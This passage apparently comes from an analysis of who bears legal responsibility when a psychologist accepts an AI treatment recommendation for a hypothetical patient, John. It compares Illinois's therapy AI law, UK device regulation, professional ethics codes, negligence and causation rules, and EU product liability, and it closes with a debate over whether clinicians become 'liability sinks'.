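Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary support, but they must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any recommendations or treatment plans it generates.

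If John's psychologist worked in Illinois, she could therefore accept the suggestion after reviewing it. The Act does not define "review", so writing down her reason for accepting it would be safer than just clicking "approve".

Another provision of the Act, which could cause more trouble, forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states", with no exception for output that a human has reviewed. A screen showing that John has a 58% probability of having panic disorder might break this rule. A screen showing that clinicians chose the panic programme for 58 of 100 similar patients would be easier to defend.

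The Act requires written consent for AI support only when the professional records or transcribes a session, so the psychologist could run John's questionnaires through the software without his written consent. The Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the review rule does not cover a psychiatrist using the same program. Fines of up to $10,000 per violation go to the state, and John would have to sue to get compensation.

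### The British position

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Its guidance *Digital Mental Health Technology*, written with NICE, lists recommending therapeutic options among the tasks likely to give a tool a medical purpose. The tool must also target a clinical condition, and use within an NHS service suggests that it does. A trained model that recommends CBT or counselling to a Talking Therapies clinician would almost certainly have a medical purpose. To be a medical device, it must also have enough functionality, which a simple electronic leaflet might lack.

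Great Britain still bases its device rules on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The same recommender might therefore be in class I in Sheffield, where the company could certify it itself, and in class IIa in Belfast, where it would need outside approval. The MHRA considers labels, instructions and advertising when it judges what a product is for, so a company cannot avoid the rules by calling its recommender "informational" in the small print.

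NICE may review a product's clinical and economic evidence for use in the NHS, but its approval would not justify a poor choice for a particular patient. The standards are still developing. The MHRA and NICE began the second phase of their joint project in May 2026 and plan to continue it until autumn 2028. A British standard for clinical studies of these tools is due in early 2027.

If John's clinician suspected that the recommendation had contributed to his decline, she could report it through the Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices. The company would have to consider whether the incident was reportable. The MHRA recently added incorrect AI assessments to the examples in its reporting guidance for manufacturers.

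### What psychologists' own rules add

The American Psychological Association's ethics code covered automated interpretation long before the current AI models existed. Under Standard 9.09, psychologists must select scoring and interpretation services based on evidence of their validity, and they remain responsible for how they apply and interpret the results. Under the association's 2025 guidance on AI in health service psychology, psychologists also remain responsible for final decisions and should not rely blindly on AI recommendations.

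British practitioner psychologists work under a similar rule from their regulator, the Health and Care Professions Council. They are personally responsible for their decisions and must be able to justify them.

The American requirement to check validity is harder to meet. PrISM's published results validate it only for predicting clinicians' choices, so a psychologist could cite them only if she used it for that purpose. An employed psychologist may also have had no say in which software her clinic bought.

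The table brings together what each party had to do in John's case.

| Place | Company | Clinic | Psychologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, January 2027 | Get the device assessed, provide clinical evidence, report serious incidents | Use health data lawfully, support staff's understanding of AI | Make and justify her own clinical judgement |
| EU, once the high-risk duties apply | Also design the software for human oversight | Also assign capable overseers, monitor the system, keep logs | No separate AI Act duty if employed |
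| Illinois | Follow FDA device rules unless the software meets all four criteria | Offer therapy only through licensed professionals | Review and approve the recommendation, keep full responsibility |
| England | Certify and register the device, report serious incidents | Assess the clinical risks of introducing the software | Take personal responsibility and be able to justify the choice |

### What John would have to prove

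Breaking one of these rules does not automatically entitle a patient to compensation. If John sued for negligence in England, his claim would normally be against the psychologist's employer. He would have to show that no responsible body of professionals would have acted as she did, which is difficult when both programmes are defensible. He might have a stronger claim if nobody had told him about the depression programme, because clinicians must tell patients about reasonable alternatives.

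John would also have to show that the choice caused the harm. Suppose 10 of 100 patients like him get clearly worse in the panic programme and 6 of 100 in the depression programme. About four of those ten would then have avoided this decline in the depression programme, so the chance that the choice caused John's decline is about 40%. An English court normally requires more than 50%. No existing model can estimate these figures for the four Danish programmes.

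A claim about John's later care would avoid much of this difficulty. If his weekly scores rose for a month and nobody contacted him, he would not need to prove that the first choice of treatment was wrong.

Denmark compensates many treatment injuries through a public scheme that does not require the patient to prove that a particular professional was at fault. The company could also be liable under the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. John would have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused his harm, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove, a court could presume the defect or the causal link once he had shown that it was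 likely.

A suggestion can turn out badly without the software being defective. Even when PrISM works as designed, its suggestions differ from the judgments of the clinic's psychologists for more than one patient in five. A much clearer example of a defect would be software that read a blank panic questionnaire as a score of zero.

### Does a named professional protect patients?

The Illinois legislators wanted qualified people to deliver therapy and to protect the public from unregulated AI. When one professional is responsible, John knows whom to ask and whom to complain about. The psychologist can lose her licence, which gives her a personal reason to be careful, and she can find out things that the software cannot. Without a named person, the clinic could blame the company for a bad suggestion, and the company could blame the clinic for following it.

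Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for artificial intelligence*, warning that clinicians may be blamed for recommendations they had little influence over. John's psychologist did not choose the software or see its training data, and she cannot test it on a thousand patients. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that telling her to be careful will not reliably make her notice the software's errors.

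This objection is strongest against the Illinois Act, which makes the professional responsible for the software's output without giving her any right to information from its developer. The FDA's test encourages developers to provide that information, but software that passes the test avoids the agency's review, so the psychologist and her clinic may be the only people who check it. The AI Act divides the work more sensibly between the company and the clinic, but most of its protection will not take effect for years.

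Fear of blame could also make psychologists more likely to follow an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge a physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice before a patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they did not similarly favour a physician who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

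The experiment concerned a drug dose, but its result raises a problem for clinician-choice models, which by design tend to suggest what most clinicians would do. A psychologist worried about a lawsuit would have a reason to accept PrISM's suggestion even when John's history supported a different choice. Making her solely responsible could therefore weaken the independent judgement that the rule is meant to ensure.

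It is fair to hold the psychologist responsible for what she can check, including John's history, his safety, his wishes and his progress in treatment. The company should answer for the model's validity and for telling users its limits, and the clinic for buying suitable software and giving staff enough time to question it. A Danish clinic could introduce this division of responsibility before 2028 through a purchase contract that requires the company to disclose what the model was trained to predict, report its errors for each programme and notify the clinic before every retraining.
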